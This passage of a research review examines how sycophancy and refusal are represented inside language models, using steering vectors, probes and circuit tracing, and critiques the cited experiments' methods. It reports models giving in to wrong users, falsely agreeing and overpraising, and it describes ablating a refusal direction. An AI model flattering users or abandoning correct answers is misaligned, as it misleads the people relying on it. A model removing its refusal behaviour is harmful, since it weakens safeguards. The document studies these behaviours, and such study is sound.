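| A belief | 57.4 → 21.8 | 51.3 → 48.3 |
| A belief with a stated reason | 89.7 → 79.2 | 72.1 → 70.1 |

Without the warning, users' wishes shifted Llama's answers as much as their beliefs did, and shifted Qwen's considerably more than beliefs did. If the models' answers shifted only because they treated claims as evidence, wishes should have had little effect. The warning was most effective against wishes and least effective against stated reasons, which suggests that accommodating the user and updating on information are at least partly separate.

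Another possible explanation for the effect of the wishes is that the models were following an instruction, since "I'd be pleased if you said B", one of the other wordings, is close to a request. The warning also cut Llama's score on a trivia test from 62% to 37%. A cleaner test would compare a user's wish with an equally explicit wish from someone outside the conversation.

Pruning the 1,000 weights did not consistently reduce exaggerated praise for users' work or excessive validation of their views. Those cases often have no single answer for a user's claim to change, so a disposition to please may play a larger role in them than in disputes about facts.

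## Directions for false agreement, true agreement and praise

Pruning the weights behind factual agreement did not consistently reduce praise, so models may have no single disposition to please the user. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested this possibility in the residual stream by extracting separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise, then checking whether steering one behaviour changed the others.

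### Four kinds of reply

The experiment crosses the truth of the user's claim with whether the reply agrees.

| | User's claim is false | User's claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Reply agrees | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
| Reply disagrees | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

The questions were sums and short facts from nine datasets, such as which country a city is in. Vennemeyer and colleagues also added compliments to some replies, whether or not the user's claim was true. The users introduced themselves as professors, so a remark about 18 − 12 would not justify calling them brilliant. Control phrases such as "perfectly adequate" were positive but not flattering.

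A filter removed questions whose answers the model might not know. When asked neutrally, the model had to assign the right answer about 2.7 times the probability of the best alternative and give that answer in at least 80% of 50 samples. On the remaining questions, the main model, Qwen3 30B, accepted nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. The examples of sycophantic agreement must therefore have come mostly from replies written for the dataset, which the model read but did not generate. Vennemeyer and colleagues took the directions from the end of these replies.

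### How one agreement direction becomes two

In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to separate around layer 10, and their similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. In the early layers of Llama 3.3 70B, the directions identified 99.8% of disagreements but barely distinguished the two kinds of agreement. In the late layers, they identified more than 90% of each kind.

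Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents the two kinds of agreement separately. However, a model with just one signal for agreement and one for truth would produce the same geometry. Suppose a false claim adds *j* to an activation's first coordinate, and agreeing adds *a* to its second. The four groups then sit at (*j*, *a*), (0, *a*), (*j*, 0) and (0, 0). If the groups are equally large, subtracting the average of the other three from each kind of agreement gives

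$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{false}}=\tfrac{2}{3}(j,\,a),\qquad \mathbf{r}_{\text{true}}=\tfrac{2}{3}(-j,\,a),\qquad \cos=\frac{a^2-j^2}{a^2+j^2}$$

These directions are the two diagonals of a rectangle whose sides are truth and agreement. The cosine between them is 1 if the early layers carry no signal for truth (*j* = 0), and 0 if the truth and agreement signals are equally strong. The measured cosine of 0.07 corresponds to a truth signal 93% as strong as the agreement signal. The sycophantic agreement direction could therefore be a blend of two signals, as the original refusal direction may be.

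The truth signal could be a judgment that the user is wrong or that the reply is false, and both give the same cosine. The two kinds of disagreement could be used to distinguish them, because when a reply wrongly contradicts the user, the reply is false but the user is right. An experimenter would subtract the average for genuine agreement from the average for sycophantic agreement and score both kinds of disagreement along the resulting direction.

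| What the difference tracks | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| The user is wrong | High | Low |
| The reply is false | Low | High |
| Sycophantic agreement only | Low | Low |

The published confusion matrices put both kinds of disagreement in one class, so they can't show whether the signal reflects a judgment about the reply or about the user's claim. Its position slightly favours the reply. In Llama 3.3 70B, directions from the reply's last token had an AUROC of 0.97 on sums and 1.00 on general claims, but directions from two tokens earlier had only 0.68 and 0.56. A judgment about the user's claim could have formed before the reply began. Still, closing tokens often summarise the text before them, so the model may have judged the claim earlier and repeated the result at the end.

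### Whether the steering was selective

To test whether the model uses these directions separately, Vennemeyer and colleagues added the vectors for sycophantic agreement and praise, and subtracted the vector for genuine agreement. The table gives the change in the intended behaviour, averaged over layers, followed by the largest change in either of the others, both in percentage points.

| Direction | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
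|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 / 1.02 | 10.40 / 1.51 | 7.09 / 0.55 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.67 / 0.40 | 4.13 / 0.24 | 7.55 / 2.20 |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.34 / 0.42 | 3.86 / 0.00 | 38.75 / 7.89 |

A single agreement direction could have produced the first two rows, so they are weaker evidence of independence than they appear. Before steering, the model already agreed with nearly all the true claims, so adding such a direction could only increase false agreement. It agreed with almost no false claims, so subtracting the direction could only reduce true agreement. The praise row doesn't have this problem, because false agreement had room to rise when the praise vector was added.

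A fairer test used TruthfulQA questions without the knowledge filter. Qwen3 30B agreed with a false claim in 49.8% of its replies and with a true one in 6.2%, so false agreement could rise or fall. Adding the sycophantic vector raised false agreement by 2.9 percentage points and true agreement by 0.1. Adding the genuine vector raised false agreement by 0.9 points and true agreement by 2.9. A single general agreement direction can't easily explain this difference, although the effects are small.

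The pattern also suggests how the truth signal works. Suppose the sycophantic vector combines a push to agree with a push towards false replies, and the genuine vector combines a push to agree with a push towards true replies. The sycophantic vector's pushes would then both favour agreeing with a false claim but oppose each other on a true one, while the genuine vector's pushes would reinforce each other only on true claims. This matches the selectivity that Vennemeyer and colleagues found. If the truth signal instead meant "the user is wrong" and discouraged agreement, the genuine vector should have been better at producing false agreement, because it would weaken that signal while adding a push to agree.

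So the direction that separates false from true agreement may push the model towards true or false answers more than it represents a judgment about the user's claim. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on changes of a few points in one model. Results from five-turn conversations gave mixed support for separate directions. The sycophantic vector made the model stop challenging a false assumption 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine vector, but the two vectors increased the number of reversals by similar amounts (0.14 and 0.10).

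### A vector that also weakens true agreement

Buchan found that steering against sycophancy can make a model less willing to agree with true statements. Buchan's dual-stance evaluation presented Llama 3 8B with both sides of 25 topics. In one prompt, a friend says that cats are better pets than dogs and asks whether the model agrees. In another, the friend says the opposite. Agreeing only that cats are better could reflect a stable preference, but agreeing with both claims suggests that the model is going along with the user. Llama agreed that cats are better in all 20 trials and that dogs are better in 95% of them.

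On seven topics, the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. Buchan classed these topics as sycophantic and compared them with the correct side of factual topics, such as the Earth being round. The steering vector was the average activation for disagreement minus the average for agreement, both taken at layer 8 just before the reply.

| | Before steering | Relative fall after steering |
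|---|---|---|
| Either side of a sycophantic topic | 93.2% agreement | 88.9% |
| Correct side of a factual topic | 95.7% agreement | 14.3% |

Testing only false claims would have missed the damage to true agreement, because the model already rejected nearly all of them. The damage also depended on the prompt. At a lower steering strength, agreement with three true statements fell from 100% to 97% in the friendly conversation, but to 70% with a neutral prompt that dropped the friendly framing and just asked whether the model agreed. Without steering, the neutral prompt had reduced agreement on sycophantic topics to 5%.

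A uniform push towards disagreement could explain the unequal falls, although Buchan argues that it can't because the starting rates were similar. Similar measured rates can come from very different underlying log-odds. If the model is 99% likely to agree about cats and 99.99% likely to agree that the Earth is round, 20 trials of each will probably show 100% agreement. Lowering both log-odds by 6 would then leave about 20% agreement on cats and 96% on the Earth. Measuring the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly would show whether a uniform push had such unequal effects here.

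Buchan also reports that the two kinds of agreement occupy distinct subspaces, although the steering vector lies about equally in both. The subspaces had a similarity of 0.153, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.317 for random splits of the same activations. This is weaker evidence than it appears. Buchan recorded the activations before the reply, and trials of the same prompt differed only in the random sampling that followed, so their activations should have been the same. The 54 activations for factual agreement came from six prompts, so they should have varied along at most five directions, but the comparison used ten.

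The separation may also partly reflect subject matter. The sycophantic prompts were mostly about preferences, such as pets or drinks, while the factual ones included topics such as vaccines and evolution. A random split doesn't rule this out, because it puts prompts on the same topics in both halves. Splitting the sycophantic prompts by topic would show how much of the separation comes from subject matter.

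### What each comparison captures

The two experiments conflict less given what each subtracted. Comparing agreement with disagreement should give a direction for agreement in general, which should affect agreement with true statements as well as false ones. Buchan's groups also differed in how often the statements were true. By a rough count from the published rates, about half of the disagreements across all topics were with false statements, but only about 6% of the agreements were. In the coordinates used above for the four groups, subtracting genuine agreement from correct disagreement gives (*j*, −*a*), which points exactly opposite to the genuine agreement direction.

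Buchan also took the vector a quarter of the way through the network and before the reply, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues found the clearest separation deeper in the network and after the reply. Depth alone can't explain the difference, because Buchan's vector also affected true agreement at layer 16, halfway through the network. An experimenter could settle the question by building both kinds of vector from the same replies and testing them on true and false claims that the model accepts about half the time.

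Even a carefully balanced comparison can capture something unintended. A common way to build a sycophancy vector, which *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses as its baseline, is to compare sycophantic and honest answers to two-option questions. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) built vectors this way from questions in which users describe their politics or other views before asking the model to choose A or B. Each letter was the sycophantic choice exactly half the time.

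In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, adding the vector lowered the average probability of choosing the sycophantic option from 0.83 to 0.65, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.57. In most of the questions the options were "Agree" and "Disagree", and adding the vector made the model more likely to choose "Agree" regardless of the user's views. When the user would have disagreed with the statement, choosing "Agree" contradicted the user. Reversing the order of the options reversed which letter the vector favoured, so the effect depended mostly on the word in the option rather than its letter.

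Yet on open-ended prompts in which users sought agreement with a mistaken belief, the vector raised the sycophancy score given by a judge model from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100. Random vectors of the same size raised it only to 27.0 on average. Agreeing with the statement and pleasing the user were the same thing in those prompts, so anyone who tested the vector only on them would have reason to call it a sycophancy direction.

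Removing an agreement direction from reward models, which score replies during training, also has inconsistent effects. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often these models abandoned a correct preference to favour the user's suggestion. Removing the direction lowered this rate from 54.5% to 30.2% in one small model on a general reasoning test, but raised it from 75.6% to 88.7% in another on mathematics questions.

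A more direct way to look for a disposition to give in is to use only cases where the user is wrong, and compare those where the model yields with those where it doesn't. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, did this with Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, reading activations just before the second answer. Their first 52 examples seemed to give a good direction, with an AUROC of 0.81, but the AUROC fell to 0.53 on questions left out of the calculation. When activations have 1,536 coordinates, a difference-in-means vector can separate a few dozen examples even if their labels are meaningless.

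With more data, the best AUROC was 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama. The same method had an AUROC of 1.00 for detecting whether the user had objected at all. Genadi and colleagues had detected sycophancy with 99.6% accuracy using a probe on the residual stream of Gemma 3 4B. The larger model may explain some of the difference, but the model's own apology may also have revealed the outcome.

Aamir and Bin Adil always took the most likely next token, so the prompt fully determined each answer. The small models' answers therefore weren't random, despite the null result. Whatever determined them was either outside the last token's residual stream or not arranged along one direction within it.

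Llama and Qwen also differed in which kind of pressure worked best. In Llama, an appeal to the user's feelings changed correct answers to wrong ones 52.4% of the time, compared with 37.8% for simple doubt. In Qwen, the rates were 37.7% for appeals to feelings and 49.7% for simple doubt. A user being upset is not evidence that an answer is wrong, so Llama's response looks more like pleasing the user than Qwen's does.

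| Comparison | What the vector should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement minus agreement | Action, plus truth if the groups are unbalanced | Buchan |
| Sycophantic agreement minus all other replies | Action and truth together | Vennemeyer and colleagues |
| Wrong users minus right users | Mostly judgment | Pandey |
| Giving in minus standing firm, before the reply | Mostly action | Aamir and Bin Adil |

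### Facts, opinions and motives

Models can give in to users on opinions as well as facts. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn compared the two in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. In each conversation, a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant pushes back, and the user insists with a phrase such as "That's completely incorrect." The model then writes the next reply. For each kind of conversation, the researchers subtracted the average activation when the model stood firm from the average when it gave in.

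The factual and opinion vectors had a cosine similarity of +0.84 in Gemma 3 12B and −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how many percentage points steering could move the rate of sycophancy.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual sycophancy, factual vector | 68 | 22 |
| Factual sycophancy, opinion vector | 64 | 11 |
| Opinion sycophancy, opinion vector | 80 | 59 |
| Opinion sycophancy, factual vector | 82 | 19 |

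The vectors were almost interchangeable in Gemma but not in Llama. Probes trained on one kind of conversation also worked better on the other kind in Gemma, with an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.91, than in Llama, where it was 0.61 or 0.70. This agreement between methods is useful because, as Ying and colleagues point out, ordinary cosine similarity is an unreliable guide to whether a probe for truth will work on another task.

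Gemma's shared direction may partly reflect a stock apology. The activations came from the end of the reply, and one of Gemma's replies began "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" A classifier that used only the words of the replies identified sycophancy nearly as well as the probes, with AUROCs of 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, compared with the probes' 0.98 and 0.93. Steering towards such an opening could make the model give in on both facts and opinions. The wording of Llama's replies was a weaker sign of sycophancy.

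This experiment divides sycophancy by subject but doesn't test whether it divides into judgment and action. The user is always wrong in the factual conversations, and the opinion conversations have no agreed truth, so neither vector compares true claims with false ones. Both vectors mostly represent the act of giving in. Gemma seems to have one way of giving in for both subjects, while Llama seems to have two. The nearly perpendicular directions that Pandey found for facts and opinions don't show whether a model has one way or two, because they came from different kinds of comparison and might differ even in a model with only one.

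Sycophancy might also divide by motive. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, gave Gemma 2 system prompts describing people who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Across 948 situations, a judge model that saw only the replies identified the prompted motive 57.8% of the time, while probes on the activations identified it with perfect accuracy from layer 14. Perfect separation isn't surprising, because different system prompts produce different activations regardless of how the model uses those differences.

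Probes also reached 96.7% without those prompts, when only the situation suggested the motive, but the situations then differed too, and a probe could detect those differences. The three types shared one dominant direction, and removing the directions specific to a type changed the model's predictions by less than 7%. The model may represent why a character would agree without needing that information to produce agreement.

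Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, but adding almost any of them made the model decline. Those refusals had different reasons but the same outcome. Giving in about a fact and giving in about an opinion also have the same outcome, and in Gemma their vectors were as interchangeable as the refusal vectors. Llama is a counterexample, so the comparison with refusal may hold only for some models. Agreement and praise are a poor test of the comparison because they are different outcomes.

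### Praise as a separate behaviour

In all five models that Vennemeyer and colleagues studied, the praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both agreement directions. In Qwen3 30B, the cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 at every layer. Praise could be detected from about layer 8 onward, well before the two kinds of agreement separated. These results are the clearest evidence against a single direction for pleasing the user, at least for flattery and factual agreement.

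But the steering test for praise was narrow. The researchers had the model continue the words "you are" and used a classifier to decide whether the next adjective was flattering. This measures how readily the model compliments someone, but not whether it would volunteer a compliment in an ordinary reply. The effect on agreement was larger in Llama 3.1 8B than in the Qwen models.

Praise could have an evaluation component of its own, a judgment of whether the user's work is any good. The experiment couldn't find one because none of its praise was deserved. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, provide a way to measure what was missing. They score the quality of a contribution, *V*, and the quality expected from that user, *E*, each from 0 to 1. For each type of praise, the warranted amount *W* and the excess *X* are

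$$W=\alpha\,\sigma\big(\beta_0+\beta_1(V-E)\big),\qquad X=\max(0,\,P-W)$$

Here *P* is the amount of praise in the reply, σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the constants come from human judgments. A five-year-old who solves a simple sum exceeds expectations and deserves more praise than an engineer who solves it. Measured against human labels, this measure had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.70 for a general judge model. Two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately about which praise was excessive, so the standard is partly a matter of taste.

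Excess praise appeared in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4 and 29.0% from Qwen3 30B. The rate depended heavily on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised too much in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning but only 0.3% of those about chemistry. The quality of a moral argument is harder to assess than the correctness of a chemistry answer, so some excess praise may come from models failing to notice that the work is weak. Moral discussions may also prompt more compliments.

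Activations could help to decide between these explanations. An experimenter would pair both good and poor contributions with replies that praise them and replies that don't, and ask the model to assess each contribution in a separate conversation. If the activations still distinguished poor contributions from good ones when the model praised both, flattery would involve a judgment of quality that the current praise direction leaves out. Qwen3 30B would be a convenient model to test, since it fairly often overpraises and its praise direction is already known.

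## How much of refusal and of sycophancy a single direction explains

If agreement and praise have separate directions, a single "sycophancy vector" could change how a model treats its users but still leave out much of what makes it sycophantic. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) measures how much one direction leaves out for both refusal and sycophancy in Qwen 2.5 7B.

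### Trait vectors from opposing instructions

Their sycophancy vectors follow a method that Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A language model turns a description of the trait into pairs of system prompts, one telling a chat model to show the trait and the other to avoid it. The chat model then answers the same questions under both prompts, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 (trait absent) to 100.

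*Neural Transparency* (2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3.2 3B with five pairs of prompts and 400 answers. It kept answers from the trait-promoting prompts that scored above 50 and answers from the opposite prompts that scored below 50. The trait vector is the difference between the two sets' means. Researchers usually average over the tokens of the reply, but *Persona Matters* (2026) also describes averaging over the tokens of the prompt or using only the prompt's last token.

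The questions are the same on both sides, so a judgment that the user is wrong should mostly cancel out, leaving the action and anything else the instruction changes. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu gave their judge model a definition of sycophancy that covers excessive agreement, praise and validation, so their vector probably averages over several behaviours.

The method works better for sycophancy than it would for helpfulness, because it is hard to show that a vector makes an already helpful model more helpful. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the method to 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b, and sycophancy was among the traits that steering increased most. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were already strong without steering, and adding their vectors raised the scores by an average of only 3.8 points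 in Qwen and 2.4 in gpt-oss.

### Splitting the network at the vector

At a chosen layer, each token's activation has a single coordinate along the trait vector. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu asked which earlier parts of the network produce that coordinate and which later parts respond to it.

They traced individual connections between components, as path patching does. Each connection is an edge, and a set of edges is a circuit. A reconstruction circuit lies before the vector and rebuilds its coordinate, while a transmission circuit lies after the vector and carries a change in that coordinate to the words of the reply.

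To find a circuit, they compared a "clean" run of the model with a "corrupted" one and used gradients to estimate how much each edge contributed to the difference. They then scored the circuit *C* on some measurement *m*:

$$F=\frac{m(C\text{ clean, rest corrupted})-m(\text{corrupted})}{m(\text{clean})-m(\text{corrupted})}$$

$$N=\frac{m(\text{clean})-m(C\text{ corrupted, rest clean})}{m(\text{clean})-m(\text{corrupted})}$$

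*F* is the share of the difference that the circuit can produce by itself, and *N* is the share that disappears without it. They call a circuit faithful if *F* is at least 85%.

### Restoring one coordinate for refusal

For refusal, the clean run was an ordinary run on a harmful request. In the corrupted run, the researchers ablated the refusal direction at every layer. A connected circuit of 699 of the 260,956 edges was enough to rebuild the refusal coordinate at layer 15 almost completely (*F* = 98.8%).

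Their main test used a larger set, the 3,000 edges that ranked highest for rebuilding the coordinate. They set these edges to their corrupted values, then restored only the refusal coordinate at layer 15 for every prompt token.

| Condition | Refusal log-odds |
|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 4.943 |
| 3,000 edges corrupted | −9.734 |
| Same, with the coordinate restored | 4.099 |
| Same, with the whole layer-15 state restored | 4.943 |

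Restoring the coordinate recovered 94.2% of the loss:

$$\frac{4.099-(-9.734)}{4.943-(-9.734)}\approx 0.942$$

Log-odds of 4.099 still mean about a 98% chance of opening with a refusal. Corrupting random sets of edges hardly changed the log-odds, so the 3,000 edges clearly matter. Once the coordinate was corrected, any other changes that corrupting those edges had caused by layer 15 made little difference.

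However, the design favours this result. The corrupted values came from a run where the only edit was removing the refusal direction, and the researchers chose the edges for how well they could rebuild the coordinate. The damage therefore probably lay mostly along that direction, where restoring one number could repair it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu accept that the test doesn't show all natural refusal to be one-dimensional. The test also measured only how the reply would begin.

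Splitting the network at layer 15 also explained refusal with fewer edges. A circuit built in two halves that met at that layer reached 85.6% faithfulness with 10,699 edges. The same number of edges chosen by a direct search from input to output reached 71.1%, and a connected circuit from the direct search needed 21,605 edges to match the two halves. But the whole layer-15 state passed between the halves, so the result is better evidence for the choice of layer than for the single coordinate.

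### Replacing one coordinate for sycophancy

For sycophancy, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu first stored a sycophantic answer and a normal answer to each question. They then ran the model on each question twice, once with an instruction to be sycophantic and once with an instruction not to be. They measured the model's preference between the two answers as the average log-probability of the sycophantic answer's tokens minus that of the normal answer's tokens.

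The preference averaged 0.251 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.146 under the other. The difference, 0.397, is the natural effect they wanted to explain, meaning the effect without any edits to the activations. They then replaced parts of the sycophantic run's layer-20 state, at each token of the answer, with the values from the other run.

| Part of the state replaced | Share of the effect removed |
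|---|---|
| Coordinate along the sycophancy vector | 29.7% |
| Everything except that coordinate | 48.5% |
| Whole state | 80.8% |

One direction out of 3,584 therefore has a large effect, but the rest of the state has a larger one. Even replacing the whole state left about a fifth of the effect, probably because later layers could still attend to the instruction in the prompt.

Each of the first two rows measures a separate intervention that leaves something different in place, so the rows are not shares of a total. Suppose a model is sycophantic if either of two signals is present. Replacing one signal then removes none of the sycophancy, while replacing both removes all of it. If the model instead needs both signals, replacing either one removes all of the sycophancy, and the two "shares" add up to 200%.

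In this case the figures are nearly additive. Replacing the coordinate alone removed 29.7 percentage points, and replacing it after the rest of the state had been replaced removed another 32.3. On average, the coordinate's effect depended little on the rest of the state, though larger interactions on individual questions could have cancelled out.

The circuits also suggest that much of sycophancy does not pass through this direction. Ablating a set of 50 edges that differed between the two instructions lowered the judged sycophancy score from 80.2 to 45.9, while ablating a matched random set lowered it only to 72.0. But the 50 selected edges recovered only 8.7% of the difference in the coordinate.

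Steering along the layer-20 direction lowered the score from 80.2 to 38.7, and nearly all of this effect passed through a small circuit of 2,998 edges. The score was 39.4 when the effect could travel only through that circuit and 80.0 when the researchers blocked it. Rebuilding the coordinate from the input was much harder. Even the largest connected circuit they tested, with 14,656 edges, reached only 77.1% faithfulness.

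### Steering at the prompt and during the reply

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also extracted a sycophancy direction from the end of the prompt, at layer 15. On 300 questions, steering against it at every prompt token closed 54.5% of the gap in judged sycophancy between the two instructions. Steering against the layer-20 direction during the reply closed 21.0%. Doing both closed 74.9%, which is close to the sum of the separate effects.

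These figures are consistent with either one mechanism or two. One mechanism could set up sycophancy while the model reads the prompt, and another could maintain it while the model writes. But if sycophancy depended on a single running total, the effects of two pushes that each lowered the total would also add up.

The interventions differed in too many ways to decide between these explanations. They used different vectors at different layers, and the reply intervention began only after the model had chosen its first token. In the transmission experiment, the researchers also applied the layer-20 direction to the prompt and the first token, and the score fell by roughly 70% of the gap. The steering strengths may not have matched, but the choice of tokens could explain much of the reply intervention's weaker effect. A cleaner test would use one vector at one layer and vary only the tokens.

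### Why 94% and 30% are hard to compare

The 94% figure for refusal and the 30% figure for sycophancy come from tests that differ in almost every respect, so they don't show that a single direction explains more of refusal than of sycophancy.

| | Refusal test | Sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the behaviour | Harmful request | Instruction to be sycophantic |
| Comparison run | Same request, refusal direction ablated | Same question, opposite instruction |
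| Intervention | Restore a coordinate after damage | Replace a coordinate in an intact run |
| Measurement | Odds of opening with a refusal | Preference between two stored answers |

The choice of comparison run probably matters most. Ablating one direction creates a difference that starts out one-dimensional, while changing an instruction can alter the activations in many ways. Reblitz-Richardson's patching between similarly worded harmful and harmless requests is closer to the sycophancy test, and there the part along the harm direction reproduced at most 59% of the full effect. That figure is for the harm direction rather than the refusal direction, but it suggests that refusal would also score well below 94% on such a test.

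Sycophancy might also seem to involve more than one direction here because the model was following an instruction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* found that one direction controlled safety refusals, while even five did not control refusals that the prompt had asked for. A model that agrees with a mistaken user without being told to might depend more heavily on one direction, or on a different one.

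A fair comparison would use the same replacement test on both traits, but nobody has reported such an experiment. The experimenter would pair refused requests with similar accepted ones, pair spontaneous agreement with spontaneous correction, and replace only the trait coordinate in each case.

### Testing for a direction before the model gives in

Aamir and Bin Adil, who found no usable direction for giving in to an objecting user in small Qwen and Llama models, studied spontaneous sycophancy. Their validation protocol is worth describing because most claims about trait directions would benefit from it:

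1. Compare cases of giving in and standing firm on the same question, so that the topic can't separate them.
2. Leave out every example of one question, build the direction from the others, and score the omitted examples. Repeat this for each question.
3. Shuffle the labels within each question 20 times and repeat the whole procedure, to see what scores meaningless labels produce.
4. Run the same procedure on a direction that should exist, such as whether the user objected at all.

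They set a minimum AUROC of 0.70 in advance and also required a score more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average. Both models scored far below 0.70. Qwen's best score was just above its shuffled threshold of 0.574, which is weak evidence because it was the highest of 28 layers. Llama's best score was below its threshold of 0.581.

The null result covers one kind of direction at one token, and larger models might still have a clear one. Aamir and Bin Adil also skipped the steering test because the direction had failed the reading test. That was a reasonable use of limited effort, but how well a direction reads a behaviour does not always predict how well it steers it. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between how far apart two groups of activations lay and how well the resulting vector steered.

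Models a few times larger do contain some advance information about whether they will give in. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) read activations just before a model's first answer, before the user had objected. For Qwen3 4B with short replies, the model's confidence in its answer predicted whether it would later give in, with an AUROC of 0.747. Adding a probe on the activations raised this to 0.804. The probe alone never significantly outperformed confidence, so its signal was a modest supplement.

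Lee's results on reply length suggest that a direction read before the reply may be a weak predictor because the model has not yet reached its decision. A probe that Lee trained to predict when models would correct a wrong answer also predicted when they would abandon a right one, but only if replies were cut short. When Qwen3 4B could write up to 1,024 tokens, the probe predicted nothing beyond what confidence already did. The activations before the reply were the same in both conditions, so the written reasoning must have changed the outcome.

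Steering, too, affected more than sycophancy. In Qwen3 4B, when the model answered without reasoning first, one vector cut the rate of abandoning right answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the rate of correcting wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%. The vector controlled whether the model changed its answer in either direction.

### Vectors made for other purposes

A vector can reduce sycophancy even if it was not built from examples of sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* took role vectors from a library released with *The Assistant Axis* (2026) and compared them with a targeted vector built from sycophantic and honest answers. On philosophy questions where the user had stated an opinion, the vectors for a sceptic, a devil's advocate and a judge had, on average, 68% of the targeted vector's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. The cosine similarity between each of these role vectors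 and the targeted vector was below 0.17 in absolute value.

The Gemma result is more convincing than the Qwen result, because in Qwen random vectors of the same size also reduced sycophancy. They reduced it by 0.76 on the log-odds scale, compared with 1.70 to 2.27 for the three role vectors, and the effects of the random vectors varied widely. Vectors for agreeable roles such as a peacekeeper did not reliably increase sycophancy, so a role's name doesn't reliably predict its vector's effect. The comparison also left out the sycophancy vector that Chen's recipe would produce, so we don't know whether it would do better than the vectors tested.

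Vectors with low cosines can still work through similar mechanisms. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced three refusal vectors made by different methods through the later layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, yet their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more, and a circuit found for one vector also carried the effects of the others. The role vectors might also share circuits, but nobody has traced them.

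Some directions affect both refusal and sycophancy. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that moving activations towards greater emotional arousal made models refuse less and agree with users more. Arousal is a poor explanation of either trait, and may just influence how readily a model complies.

However, changing sycophancy does not reliably change refusal, even though the same intervention can affect both. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) added a sycophancy feature to the activations of Qwen 3.5 models while training them on sycophantic replies, then removed it after training. Because the feature had supplied some of the sycophancy during training, the models learned less of it. In the 35-billion-parameter model, sycophancy was 62.0% lower than after ordinary training on the same replies, but refusal of harmful requests was only 2.1% higher. Using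 random directions instead of the sycophancy feature could increase refusal by as much.

### What control leaves unexplained

Adding a vector to produce a behaviour is often easier than removing one to stop it. Jain and colleagues added eight directions to neutral runs of Gemma 2 and reproduced 98% of the shift towards agreement to win approval, 86% for agreement out of warmth and 40% for agreement to avoid conflict. Removing the same directions from sycophantic runs had very little effect. Refusal looks different, since ablation works well there, but Arditi and colleagues ablated their direction at every layer and token position, while Jain and colleagues removed theirs at one layer and only at the last token.

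Steering can also work by changing activations in ways that don't occur when the model runs normally. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested vectors for translating words into Spanish and for changing verbs to the past tense. The effective vectors were 26 and 77 times as long as the change in activations when the models received proper examples of these tasks. Vectors shrunk to the natural length had almost no effect. Copying the natural activation into the same place also had almost no effect, which suggests that the models normally use information from other layers or tokens as well.

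Shih and colleagues also give an example of stronger evidence. They trained a model to track a state through a sequence of moves, then edited its internal record of the current state. The model applied the next move to the edited state, and when they changed the move, its answer changed accordingly. A vector that only made certain words more likely would not have had this effect. For refusal, the reply inversion task comes closest to this kind of test, since making a request seem harmful changed the answer to suit the question.

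*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes successful steering as finding a control handle. Showing that the model also uses this handle as a variable would require evidence that it works across different kinds of prompts, affects little else and combines properly with the model's other computations. Replacing the coordinate along a direction with values from another unsteered run adds evidence that steering can't, because it tests a difference the model produced itself. By that standard, the sycophancy direction is part of how the model follows an instruction to be sycophantic. The refusal direction has passed a repair test, which is weaker evidence about how refusal normally arises.

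Even if a replacement test showed that one coordinate carried the whole effect, it would show only where the model's disposition to act passed through, not what judgment, if any, had set it. Restoring the refusal coordinate bypasses whatever the earlier layers computed about the request. In the sycophancy experiment, the instruction could set the coordinate without the model ever judging whether the user was right.
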